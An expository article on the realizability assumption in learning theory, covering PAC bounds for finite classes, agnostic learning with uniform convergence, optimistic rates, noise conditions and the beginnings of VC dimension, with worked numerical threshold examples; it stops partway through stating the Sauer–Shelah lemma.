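# The Realizability Assumption: When a Hypothesis Class Must Contain the Truth, and What Fails When It Does Not

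## What does it mean for a hypothesis class to contain the truth?

A program that learns from examples almost always searches a set of rules that its designer fixed in advance, such as all straight lines or all settings of the weights in one neural network. Learning theorists call this set the hypothesis class. The realizability assumption is that the class contains the truth, meaning the rule or probability law that generated the data. Statisticians call a problem well-specified when the assumption holds and misspecified when it fails. Leslie Valiant's original "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning, introduced in 1984, included the assumption, and many theorems on classification, regression, bandits and reinforcement learning still rely on it.

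### The learning problem

A learner receives m examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. From this sample, the learner must produce a function h that predicts y from x on new pairs from D. A loss function scores each prediction. The usual choice in classification is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In regression, where labels are real numbers, it is the squared difference between prediction and label. The average loss of h over D is its true risk, and its average loss on the sample is its empirical risk. The learner can compute only the empirical risk, so the obvious strategy, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is to choose the function in the hypothesis class that minimizes it.

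Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class H consists of eleven thresholds, with cut-offs at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each threshold labels points at or above its cut-off 1 and points below it 0. If the true cut-off is 0.3, the true rule is in H and fits every sample perfectly, so ERM always returns a rule with zero empirical risk.

The learner may not return the true cut-off of 0.3. If no sample point falls between 0.3 and 0.4, a cut-off of 0.4 fits the sample just as well, but it mislabels a tenth of future points. The chance that all m points miss that gap is 0.9^m, or about 12% for 20 points and about 0.5% for 50.

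The accuracy parameter ε is the tolerated error, and the confidence parameter δ is the tolerated probability of an unrepresentative sample. A class is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough examples, achieves true risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution under which realizability holds. The number of examples must depend only on the class, ε and δ, and the smallest number that suffices is the sample complexity. For a finite class, the sample complexity grows at most logarithmically with the number of hypotheses.

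### Why some restriction is unavoidable

The "no free lunch" theorem shows that a learner cannot avoid the need for a restricted class by considering every function. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves the theorem for binary labels. Take 2m equally likely inputs and label each by a fair coin flip. A sample of m examples reveals at most half of the labels, and any prediction on the remaining inputs is wrong half of the time. The expected error is therefore at least 1/4, so some particular labelling must give the learner an expected error at least that high. For that labelling, the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Yet the labelling itself is a perfect rule, and a learner whose class contained only that rule would have succeeded immediately. On an infinite set of inputs, the construction works for every m, so no finite sample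 size guarantees low error for every labelling.

The theorem also shows that realizability alone does not guarantee learnability. The class of all functions contains every possible true function, but it is not learnable. The assumption helps only when the class is small enough that a learner can use the data to distinguish its members.

A theorist working with a restricted class can assume realizability and require the learner to reach an error close to zero. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and requires the learner's error to come within ε of that of the best member of the class, however large that member's error is. Sutherland (2024) notes in *Statistical Learning Theory* that any agnostic learner is also a PAC learner, since the best member has zero error under realizability.

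The two targets differ when no hypothesis in the class matches the truth. Suppose the class still consists of the eleven thresholds, but the true label is 1 only on the interval from 0.3 to 0.8. No threshold can reproduce this interval. The best one still has its cut-off at 0.3 and mislabels every point above 0.8, which is a fifth of the total. A guarantee that assumes realizability does not apply here, but an agnostic guarantee does, and it bounds the error by 0.2 + ε. More data will bring ERM's error closer to 0.2 but never below it.

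### Which truth must the class contain?

In classification, realizability usually means that some h in H has zero true risk. This is slightly weaker than requiring H to contain the true rule, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, because a zero-risk rule has to agree with the truth only where data can occur. If the true cut-off were 0.37 and no inputs fell between 0.3 and 0.4, the candidates 0.3 and 0.4 would both have zero risk, although neither is the true rule. A single candidate that has zero risk under every distribution must match the truth everywhere, because a distribution could concentrate on any point of disagreement. Diochnos therefore adopts the stronger convention that H includes every rule that might be the true one.

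An infinite class can have members with risk arbitrarily close to zero even if none has zero risk. For example, this happens if the true cut-off is 0.3 and the class contains every cut-off between 0 and 1 except 0.3. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (2026) counts this case as realizable and uses the term "strict" only for classes in which some member has zero risk. For a finite class, the two definitions are equivalent.

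In regression, labels may vary even when the input stays the same, so we don't expect zero loss. The truth here is the regression function f*(x) = E[y | x], the average label at each input. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define a regression problem as realizable when the class F contains f*. If the learner must output a whole probability distribution over labels for each input, as a weather forecaster or a language model does, their definition requires the class to contain the true conditional distribution. With labels 0 and 1, these two requirements are equivalent, since the average label is the probability of a 1. With real-valued labels, the second requirement is stricter, because a class can contain a distribution with the correct average at every input but none that also has the correct spread.

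Decision problems replace labels with rewards. In a contextual bandit, the learner observes a context x, such as a patient's history, chooses an action a, and sees only that action's reward. The truth is the reward function f*(x, a), which gives the expected reward of each action in each context, and realizability means that F contains it. To adapt the threshold example, let the context be the point on the line, and let "treat" be the better action above the cut-off and "do not treat" the better one below it. The class contains one reward function for each candidate cut-off.

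In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, an action can affect later contexts, which are called states. At each step the learner is in some state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends only on the current state and the action. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s to the end of the episode when the learner follows π, and its Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy π* achieves the highest value from every state, and Q* denotes its Q-function.

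The class might describe any of these objects, and Foster and Rakhlin distinguish three versions of the assumption accordingly:

- Model realizability: a class of Markov decision processes contains the true one, with its rewards and its transition probabilities.
- Value function realizability: a class of Q-functions contains Q*.
- Policy realizability: a class Π of policies contains an optimal policy.

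Suppose the point on the line is a state and treatment moves it. If the best plan is to treat whenever the point lies at or above 0.3, the eleven threshold policies satisfy policy realizability, however complicated the movement is. To satisfy model realizability, a class of models would have to contain the exact law of that movement. The assumptions weaken from model to value to policy realizability, since a class that contains the true model yields one that contains Q*, and a class that contains Q* yields one that contains π*, but the converses fail in general. Li's thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers learning without even policy realizability, where the learner's target is the best policy in Π.

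### Noisy labels and missing truths

Noisy problems are easily confused with misspecified ones because in both cases no member of the class fits the data perfectly. Suppose the true cut-off is again 0.3, but an annotator flips each label with probability 0.1, which Diochnos calls random classification noise. A rule with error R on the clean labels disagrees with the noisy ones at rate 0.1(1 − R) + 0.9R, or 0.1 + 0.8R. The true threshold now has a 10% error rate on the noisy labels, so the zero-error version of realizability fails. But the noisy error rate rises with R, so the ranking of the candidates stays the same and ERM still targets the right rule.

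For regression, the target f* is the average label, which in this noisy problem is 0.1 below the cut-off and 0.9 above it. Let F consist of eleven step functions that jump from 0.1 to 0.9, one for each candidate cut-off. F then contains f*, so the problem is realizable despite the noise. If the truth is the interval instead, the thresholds are misspecified even if every label is clean. *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property* (Livni, 2017) lists both effects as reasons why the best member of a class may have positive error. The input may not determine the label, and the class may lack the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label at each input.

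For the squared loss, the two effects separate into a sum:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[Var(y | x)] + E[(f(x) − f*(x))²].

The cross term vanishes because f*(x) is by definition the mean of y at x. The variance term is the noise, which does not depend on f; in the example it equals 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The remaining term measures how far f is from the truth. If F contains f*, then a function whose loss is close to the smallest in the class must also be close to f*. Foster and Rakhlin observe that good prediction and good estimation then become the same goal.

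### Approximation error and estimation error

Adding the 10% label noise to the interval example shows where a learner's error comes from. The Bayes classifier, here the interval itself, has an error of 0.10. The best threshold has a clean error of 0.2 and a noisy error of 0.26. Suppose an unrepresentative sample leads ERM to return the cut-off 0.4, which has a clean error of 0.3 and a noisy error of 0.34. Sutherland would divide this 0.34 into an irreducible error of 0.10, an approximation error of 0.16 (the extra error from using thresholds at all) and an estimation error of 0.08 (the extra error from choosing the wrong threshold). Only the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count the irreducible part as approximation error, which would make the approximation error 0.26 here. Readers who compare theorems from different sources need to check which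 convention applies.

Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. Sutherland illustrates this by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to a small dataset whose regression function is a cubic. A straight line, which cannot represent the cubic, has a mean squared test error of 1.22, and a fitted cubic has an error of 0.34. A polynomial of degree 14 has a training error of 0.00 but a test error of about 778,000, even though its class includes all cubics and therefore contains the truth.

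### How far is the truth from the class?

When realizability fails, the misspecification level measures the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the class. Its value depends on how distance is defined. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) uses the average absolute difference between a member f and the truth f*, E|f(x) − f*(x)|, among other averages. For a finite class, realizability means that the smallest such difference is zero. The uniform distance, which is the largest difference at any single input, is stricter.

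The choice of distance can change whether a class looks well-specified. In the noisy interval problem, the step function at 0.3 differs from f* only on the points above 0.8, where the difference is 0.8. A fifth of the data falls there, so the average difference is 0.16, while the uniform distance is 0.8. If only 1% of the data fell there, the average difference would drop to 0.008 and the class would look almost well-specified, but the uniform distance would still be 0.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that closeness on average under the data distribution is nearer to what statistical risk measures, but allows bad behaviour in regions of negligible probability.

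Errors in a region that is rare in the data matter little if test points come from the same distribution as the sample. But a learner that acts on its predictions may change which inputs it meets, and the region can then become common. A class that contains a function close to the truth on every input protects against this, but that is a strong requirement. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) therefore replaces the worst-case error with an average over the contexts and available actions that the learner encounters, which yields tighter guarantees.

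## Why do so few examples suffice when a finite class contains the truth?

In the threshold example, a wrong cut-off was unlikely to survive 50 examples, and the same reasoning covers any finite class that contains the truth. If H is finite and some rule in it has zero true risk, then

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every rule ERM could return has true risk at most ε. The bound depends on the class only through its size.

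### The proof

We call a rule bad if its true risk is above ε. A bad rule labels a random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all m of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−εm).

H may contain many bad rules, and a single one that fits the whole sample can mislead the learner. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are strongly dependent. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the theorem's sample size.

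Neither of these steps uses realizability, so they hold for any distribution, even one with noisy labels. The assumption is needed only to connect the bound to the learner. As with the thresholds, the class contains a rule with zero true risk, which fits every sample, so ERM must return a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample. That rule is either good or a bad rule that happens to fit the sample, and the second case is unlikely by the union bound. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the samples that produce this second case "misleading".

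Suppose a learner returns a rule only when it fits the whole sample, and otherwise returns nothing. Its chance of returning a bad rule is at most δ whether or not the class contains the truth. Realizability also guarantees, before anyone sees the data, that the learner will have a rule to return.

The proof also needs to show only that no bad rule is likely to have zero empirical risk. A bad rule's empirical risk may still be far below its true risk. A rule with a true risk of 30% and an empirical risk of 5% does no harm, because some other rule has zero empirical risk and the learner will choose a rule with zero instead. Uniform convergence is a stronger property, since it requires every rule's empirical risk to be close to its true risk. Livni proves it for finite classes using Hoeffding's inequality, with a sample size that grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

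The learner must also fix the class before it sees the data. Consider a rule that memorizes the sample, giving each sampled input its observed label and every other input the label 0. It always has zero empirical risk, but if inputs are continuous and half of them have the label 1, its true risk is 1/2. The union bound does not limit this risk, because the set of all rules that memorization could produce is infinite.

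### A million rules and 1,843 examples

For a class of a million rules, with ε and δ both set to 0.01, ln(|H|/δ) is ln(100,000,000), or about 18.42. Dividing by ε gives 1,842.07, so 1,843 examples suffice, about one for every 540 rules.

The number of examples required depends much more on ε than on δ or the number of rules. A billion rules would need 2,533 examples, only 690 more than a million rules. With a million rules, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement to 2,764. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the requirement by ten.

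The logarithm is easier to understand if we think of learning as elimination. The learner starts with a list of all the rules and crosses off each one that mislabels an example. Elimination is slowest when every bad rule has a true risk just above 1%. Each new example then removes about 1% of the remaining bad rules, and 69 examples remove about half. Of a million bad rules, about 6,600 are expected to remain after 500 examples, 43 after 1,000 and one after 1,375. After 1,843 the expected number is 0.009, so the chance that any remain is below 1%. Doubling the class requires one more halving, and therefore 69 more examples, whatever the size of the original class. Worse rules disappear much sooner. A rule that is wrong on half of all inputs has only a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 20 examples.

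The true rule is never crossed off. Without that fact, a shrinking list would be no reason to trust whatever remained on it.

The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* treats the size of the class as a description length. A million rules can be numbered with 20 binary digits, so each can be described in 20 bits. A rule that fits 1,843 examples reproduces their labels from those 20 bits and the inputs. There are so few short descriptions that only very rarely will any bad rule fit all the examples by luck. A table that stores the sample also reproduces the labels, but it is as long as the data and has no predictive power.

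The logarithm of the class size can still be large. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of all predictors that can be written as a C++ program of at most a billion bits. This class is finite, so the theorem applies, but its bound at ε = 0.01 is about 69 billion examples. Sutherland notes that every class a computer can represent is finite, though the resulting bounds tend to be poor.

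### Valiant's model and learning without a list

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant studied how to learn Boolean functions, which map true-or-false variables to true or false. The learner can request random positive examples, meaning inputs on which the target function is true, and can ask an oracle whether the function is true on any input it chooses. Valiant calls a class learnable if one algorithm succeeds for every target in the class and for every distribution over that target's positive examples. This definition assumes realizability because it doesn't require the algorithm to succeed on targets outside the class.

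The definition demands more than the theorem above. The algorithm must run in polynomial time and output a member of the class. That output must never be true where the target is false, and it may miss only a small fraction of the positive examples. Both this fraction and the probability of failure may be at most 1/h, for a single parameter h. Valiant notes that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later authors use ε and δ.

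Valiant calls the learning algorithm a deduction procedure, in contrast to older approaches that treat learning as guessing a general rule from insufficient information. Realizability makes the word "deduction" reasonable, because if the truth is in the class and the labels are correct, one example that contradicts a rule proves the rule false.

Checking billions of rules one at a time is impractical, but a learner can avoid this when the rules are conjunctions. A conjunction requires certain variables to be true and others to be false, as in "x₁ and not x₂", and each of these requirements is called a literal. Each of n variables can appear plain, negated or not at all, so there are 3^n conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 variables. The learner starts with all 2n literals and deletes every literal that a positive example contradicts.

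An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* has three variables and the true rule "x₁ and not x₂". The learner starts with x₁, x₂, x₃ and their negations, and deletes each literal that a positive example contradicts. The input (1, 0, 1) is positive, so the learner deletes "not x₁", "x₂" and "not x₃". The input (1, 0, 0) is also positive, so it deletes "x₃", leaving "x₁ and not x₂". The literals of the true rule always stay because no positive example can contradict them. The learner handles 27 conjunctions by tracking six literals, and with 20 variables it would track 40.

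Valiant's algorithm for a richer class, k-CNF formulas, works the same way. A k-CNF formula is a conjunction of clauses, each an "or" of at most k literals. With t variables there are fewer than S = (2t)^(k+1) possible clauses. The algorithm starts with all of them and deletes each clause that a positive example makes false. As long as the current formula rejects more than a fraction 1/h of the positive examples, each new example has more than a 1/h chance of causing a deletion, and there can be at most S deletions. From this Valiant derives that 2h(S + ln h) examples suffice. The finite-class theorem gives a similar bound. There are at most 2^S such formulas, so with ε = δ = 1/h the theorem requires h(S ln 2 + ln h) examples, between a third and a half of Valiant's figure.

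A small sample does not guarantee a fast algorithm. The logarithm of the number of Boolean circuits of a given size is modest, so by the theorem, moderately many examples are enough to determine a good circuit. But Valiant argues that if secure encryption functions exist, no feasible algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits, since such an algorithm would break the encryption. *Understanding Machine Learning*, a later textbook, separates the two issues by leaving running time out of its basic definition. It also gives the learner both positive and negative examples and states realizability as a separate assumption. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues had already moved Valiant's model from Boolean functions to regions of space in their 1989 paper, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, and they too select the target from the class.

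### Can the bound be improved?

For some classes, the theorem's bound is much larger than necessary. Suppose the class contains a million thresholds and the learner returns the highest cut-off that fits the sample. It can err only on inputs between the true cut-off and the returned one. Its error exceeds ε only if the sample misses a band just above the true cut-off that has probability greater than ε, and the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε = δ = 0.01, 461 examples are enough, and they would also be enough for a billion thresholds. The union bound gave 1,843 because it adds a separate failure probability for each bad rule, even though any sample that fits a cut-off far above the true one also fits every cut-off in between.

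The sum in the union bound can also shrink when the learner cannot return most of the class. Li, Tromp and Vitányi observe in *Sharpening Occam's Razor* that the literal-deleting algorithm always keeps every literal of the true conjunction. If the truth has 90 literals out of 100 variables, only the other ten variables are in doubt, which leaves about 3^10, or 59,000, possible outputs instead of 3^100. By a union bound over those outputs, 1,560 examples suffice at ε = δ = 0.01, compared with 11,447 for the whole class.

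No such saving is available in general. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove this in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, with a construction that resembles the no-free-lunch argument. Suppose a class can label some set of d + 1 inputs in every possible way (the largest such number is its VC dimension). Give one of these inputs probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d. A sample of d/(32ε) examples contains on average only d/4 draws from the rare inputs, so it will often leave at least half of them unseen. If the labels are coin flips, a learner can do no better than guess on the unseen inputs, and d/2 of them, each with probability 8ε/d, give an expected error of at least 2ε. The argument applies to any learner, including one with unlimited computing power or one that may return a rule from outside the class.

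Conjunctions meet the condition. Take the n inputs in which exactly one variable is false. A conjunction of unnegated variables rejects the input where x₁ is false if it includes x₁ and accepts it otherwise, so choosing which variables to include can produce any labelling of these inputs. The lower bound is therefore of order n/ε, and the theorem's upper bound is (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε. Since ln|H| is n ln 3, the order log|H|/ε cannot be improved for this class.

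There is still a gap between the constants in the upper and lower bounds. For 20 variables and ε = δ = 0.01, the theorem gives a sample size of 2,658. Li and colleagues quote a lower bound that is the larger of two terms, one for the class and one for the confidence, and here the confidence term is about 460. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to find the best constants.

### When no rule is perfect

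Now suppose the best of the million rules errs on 1% of examples, either because the class lacks the truth or because one label in a hundred is wrong. The probability that this rule fits all 1,843 examples is 0.99^1843, or about 9 in a billion. A learner that discards every rule that errs will almost certainly discard the best one, and usually all the others too, since the chance that any of the million rules fits the whole sample is below 1%. The learner can at least conclude from an empty list that no rule in the class has zero true risk.

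A small enough departure from realizability can be harmless, but how small depends on the sample size m. If the best rule errs on average once in 10,000 examples, it fits all 1,843 examples in the sample with probability 83%. If it errs once in 1,000, the probability falls to 16%. Eliminating every rule that makes a mistake is safe only while the best rule's error rate is well below 1/m, so collecting more data makes this method more likely to discard the best rule in a slightly wrong class.

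When no rule is perfect, ERM can still keep the rule with the fewest mistakes, but the proof above no longer covers that choice. In Sutherland's account of the realizable case, the "only worry" is a bad rule with zero empirical risk. With imperfect rules, the learner has to compare counts of mistakes, and luck can affect both counts. On 1,843 examples, a rule with a 1% error makes about 18 mistakes on average, while one with a 2% error makes about 37. If the class contained one rule of the better kind and a million of the worse kind, about 400 of the worse ones would, on average, make 18 mistakes or fewer.

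## What does uniform convergence supply when a finite class may not contain the truth?

When no rule in the class is perfect, ERM can choose a bad rule because the sample happens to make that rule look better than it is or the best rule look worse. Uniform convergence limits both distortions, and it requires no assumption about where the labels come from.

### From accurate estimates to a good choice

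L(h) denotes the true risk of a rule h, and L_S(h) denotes its empirical risk on the sample S. Simovici, in *Learning via Uniform Convergence*, calls a sample ε-representative if L_S(h) is within ε of L(h) for every h in the class H. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ, a single sample size makes the sample ε-representative with probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution.

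Let ĥ be the rule that ERM returns, h* the best rule in the class and L* the true risk of h*. If the sample is ε/2-representative, then

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L(h*) + ε = L* + ε.

The middle step holds because ERM picks the rule with the smallest empirical risk. The other two steps each allow for an error of up to ε/2 in one estimate, since the empirical risk of ĥ may be lower than its true risk and that of h* may be higher.

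### The proof for finite classes

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent quantities between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). This bound applies to the empirical risk of any rule that the learner fixes in advance, but not to that of ĥ. *ERM with finite hypothesis classes* (Sutherland, 2025) explains that ĥ depends on the whole sample, so its losses on the sampled examples are not independent.

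The usual way around this problem is to control every rule in the class, because ĥ must be one of them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this a "blunt, but surprisingly accurate tool". By the union bound, the probability that any rule's empirical risk is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2|H|e^(−mε²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

For a million rules with ε = δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 19.11 and the theorem requires 382,277 examples, 207 times the 1,843 that suffice when some rule is perfect. The number of rules still matters little, and a billion of them would need about 520,000 examples. The choice of ε matters much more than before, since reducing it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the requirement by 100, to about 38 million, instead of by 10 as in the perfect-rule case.

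Sutherland tightens the bound slightly by requiring only that the sample error of h* not be much higher than its true error, and that the sample errors of the other rules not be much lower than theirs. This replaces 2|H| with |H| + 1 and reduces the number of examples needed by about 14,000. For a neural network that takes up 100 megabytes, Sutherland finds that the bound requires 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only 50%, an error within 20 percentage points of the best.

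### Telling two coins apart

A class of two rules is enough to show where 1/ε² comes from. Suppose all the data fall on a single input, which one rule labels 1 and the other labels 0. The true label is random and equals 1 with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ. The learner must work out which of these probabilities is the true one, and the wrong rule has an error 2γ higher than the right one.

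In m flips, the expected number of 1s differs from m/2 by γm, and the standard deviation is about √m/2. With γ = 0.01 and 2,500 flips, the two possible coins give 1,275 and 1,225 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 25. A learner that follows the majority picks the wrong rule about 16% of the time, and reducing this to 1% takes about 13,500 flips. Halving γ quadruples the number of flips needed. If the label were not random, a single example would be enough to identify the correct rule.

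No cleverer procedure avoids this requirement. A lemma from a textbook by Anthony and Bartlett, used in Hanneke and Moran's *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026), shows that with fewer than ln(1/(8δ))/(8γ²) flips, every procedure errs with probability above δ when the two coins are equally likely. For γ = δ = 0.01, 3,157 flips are too few. Choosing a classifier outside the class does not help, since it must still predict 0 or 1 at that input.

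An example also shows where the factor ln|H| comes from. Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs, each with its own coin, and H contains all 2^20 labellings. The learner must judge 20 separate coins, and each needs on the order of 1/γ² flips, so the total is on the order of 20/γ², where 20 = log₂|H|. Jamieson (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, accordingly describes the slower rate as tight in general, meaning that only further assumptions can improve it.

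In these examples the labels are noisy and the class contains the best possible classifier. The same difficulty can arise with clean labels when the class lacks the truth. Suppose the inputs to the eleven thresholds are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 exactly on the interval from 0.3 to 0.66. The cut-off 0.3 errs on the 34% of inputs above the interval, and the cut-off 1, which labels essentially everything 0, errs on the 36% inside it. On any sample, every other cut-off makes at least as many errors as one of these two. ERM therefore compares the number of sample points inside the interval with the number above it. A point that falls in either region has a 51.4% chance of being inside the interval, so ERM needs a large sample to choose the better cut-off reliably.

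A learner not limited to thresholds could detect that the 1s form an interval. But if the labels followed no pattern and the inputs never repeated, no learner could distinguish the labels from coin flips.

Hanneke and Moran prove that, for any fixed distribution, ERM on a finite class converges exponentially fast. If the second-best error in the class exceeds L* by a gap g, ERM returns a rule that is not optimal with probability at most 2|H|e^(−g²m/2). In the interval example g is 0.02, so with 38,500 examples ERM has at least a 99% probability of returning the cut-off 0.3, which has zero excess error. The 1/ε² rate describes the worst case because, for any sample size, some distribution has a gap too small to detect reliably with that many examples.

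### The error that remains

Like any agnostic guarantee, the theorem bounds only the excess error, L(ĥ) − L*. In the last interval example, it guarantees an error of at most 0.34 + ε, which is little better than always predicting 0. A proper learner, which must output a member of H, cannot achieve an error below 0.34 however much data it has.

Uniform convergence lets the learner estimate L*. On an ε/2-representative sample, the smallest empirical risk in the class is within ε/2 of L*. If the best of a million rules errs on 34% of 382,277 examples, then L* lies between 33.5% and 34.5%, with at least 99% confidence. This estimate doesn't separate label noise from approximation error.

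An improper learner may output any classifier, so its error can fall below L*, the lowest error in the class. Hanneke and Moran combine their method with a learner whose error approaches that of the best possible classifier under every distribution. When the class lacks that classifier, the excess error over L* can become negative. But no single sample size guarantees that this learner gets close to the best possible error under every distribution, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

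### Between a perfect rule and a poor one

Hoeffding's inequality does not use L*, so it gives the same bound whether the best rule errs once in a million examples or a third of the time. Bernstein's inequality corrects this by taking variance into account. The zero-one loss of a rule with true risk L(h) has variance L(h)(1 − L(h)), which is at most L(h), so the empirical risk of a rule that rarely errs fluctuates little.

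Let β = ln(2|H|/δ). Bernstein's inequality and the union bound show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

|L(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ √(2βL(h)/m) + 2β/(3m).

Apply this to ĥ and to h*, and use L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*) as before:

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + √(2βL*/m) + √(2βL(ĥ)/m) + 4β/(3m).

The unknown L(ĥ) now appears on both sides. This is a quadratic inequality in √L(ĥ), and completing the square gives √L(ĥ) ≤ √L* + 2√(2β/m). Squaring both sides yields

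L(ĥ) − L* ≤ 4√(2βL*/m) + 8β/m.

Jamieson writes out this derivation for the squared loss, but it uses only the facts that the loss is bounded and that its variance is at most its mean. The excess error is therefore of order √(L* ln(|H|/δ)/m) + ln(|H|/δ)/m. When L* is zero, the first term vanishes and the rate is 1/m, as in the realizable case. When L* is a positive constant, the first term dominates and the rate is 1/√m.

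For a million rules and δ = 0.01, solving the quadratic inequality exactly, instead of using the rounded constants of the final formula, gives these figures:

| Best error in the class, L* | Examples that suffice for an excess error of 1% | Bound on the excess error with 382,277 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 8,100 | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | about 11,700 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | about 27,100 | 0.22% |
| 0.1 | about 165,500 | 0.65% |

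The first row is more than four times the 1,843 examples of the elimination argument, because a bound that covers every value of L* has looser constants. Up to constants, the required sample size is (1 + L*/ε) times what it would be if some rule were perfect. At ε = 0.01, a best error of 0.001 increases the sample size only a little, while a best error of 0.1 multiplies it by about twenty in these figures. A class that misses the truth by much less than the target accuracy can therefore be treated as if it contained the truth. Benefiting from a small L* doesn't require knowing its value, which appears only in the analysis of ERM.

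Theorists call such bounds optimistic rates. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) notes that a best error of one in a trillion is indistinguishable from zero at any practical sample size. The dependence on L* is unavoidable in general. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a lower bound of the same form for every learner, with the VC dimension in place of ln|H|.

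### When noise is harmless

A high L* does not always mean slow learning. Suppose that the class contains the Bayes classifier and that L* is positive only because labels are noisy. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1 at input x. Massart's noise condition requires η(x) to be at least some distance γ from 1/2 at every input, so that no label is close to a fair coin flip. Under this condition, Binghamton University's *Fast rate under margin condition* proves that ERM on a finite class satisfies

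L(ĥ) − L* ≤ 2 ln(|H|/δ)/(γm)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof compares each rule with the Bayes classifier on the same examples. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, and the noise in the label cancels. The variance of the difference between their losses is therefore at most the probability that they disagree. Under Massart's condition, the rule's expected error is at least 2γ higher than the Bayes classifier's wherever they disagree. A rule with a small excess error can therefore disagree only rarely, which keeps the variance small.

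If an annotator flips each label with probability 0.1, γ is 0.4. For a million rules and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound requires about 9,200 examples. The table's figure for L* = 0.1, which covers every kind of error, is 165,500. But as γ shrinks towards the target accuracy ε, the bound grows to order 1/ε², as in the coin example.

Tsybakov's condition allows some inputs to have nearly random labels, provided that they are rare. The probability that η(x) lies within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)) for small t, where α lies between 0 and 1. ERM then has excess error of order (ln(|H|/δ)/m)^(1/(2−α)), without needing α as an input. This rate goes from the slow rate as α approaches 0 to the fast rate as α approaches 1. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the probability that η(x) lies within t of 1/2 is 2t, so α = 1/2 and the number of examples needed for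 excess error ε grows as 1/ε^1.5.

These results depend on the Bayes classifier being in the class. In the interval example, the labels are noiseless, so Massart's condition holds with the largest possible γ, 1/2. But the cut-offs 0.3 and 1 disagree on 70% of inputs while their errors differ by only 0.02, so a small excess error no longer implies rare disagreement. If the noiseless bound applied to the eleven thresholds, 1,500 examples would keep the excess error below 1.9% with probability 99%. But with that many examples, ERM returns the cut-off 1, whose excess error is 2%, about 17% of the time.

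## How is capacity measured when the class is infinite?

The bounds for finite classes depend on ln|H|, which is infinite if H contains every cut-off between 0 and 1. But this class is no harder to learn than one with a million thresholds. The argument for the learner that returns the highest cut-off fitting the sample does not depend on the number of thresholds, so 461 examples still suffice at ε = δ = 0.01.

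Counting the rules in a class also works badly when the class is finite but huge, as with the 100-megabyte network whose bound came to 28 billion examples. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. Even if one setting is perfect, the finite-class theorem requires about 22 billion examples to guarantee an error below 50%. Sutherland points out that the union bound treats a network and a copy with one parameter changed by 0.00001 as separate risks, although the two make nearly the same errors. The measures below all use this overlap in some way.

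### Counting labellings instead of rules

A sample can distinguish two rules only if they label at least one sampled point differently. On m distinct points, infinitely many thresholds produce only m + 1 labellings, one for each position of the cut-off among the points. The growth function Γ(m) is the largest number of labellings that the rules in a class produce on any m points. It is at most 2^m, and the VC dimension d is the largest m for which it equals 2^m.

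Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Discs in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can pick out any subset of the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no set of four points has this property. Linear classifiers with an offset have VC dimension n + 1 in n dimensions. The number of parameters is not a reliable substitute for VC dimension, since the rules that label x by the sign of sin(θx) have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

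The Sauer–Shelah lemma says that a class of VC dimension d satisfies

Γ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d,

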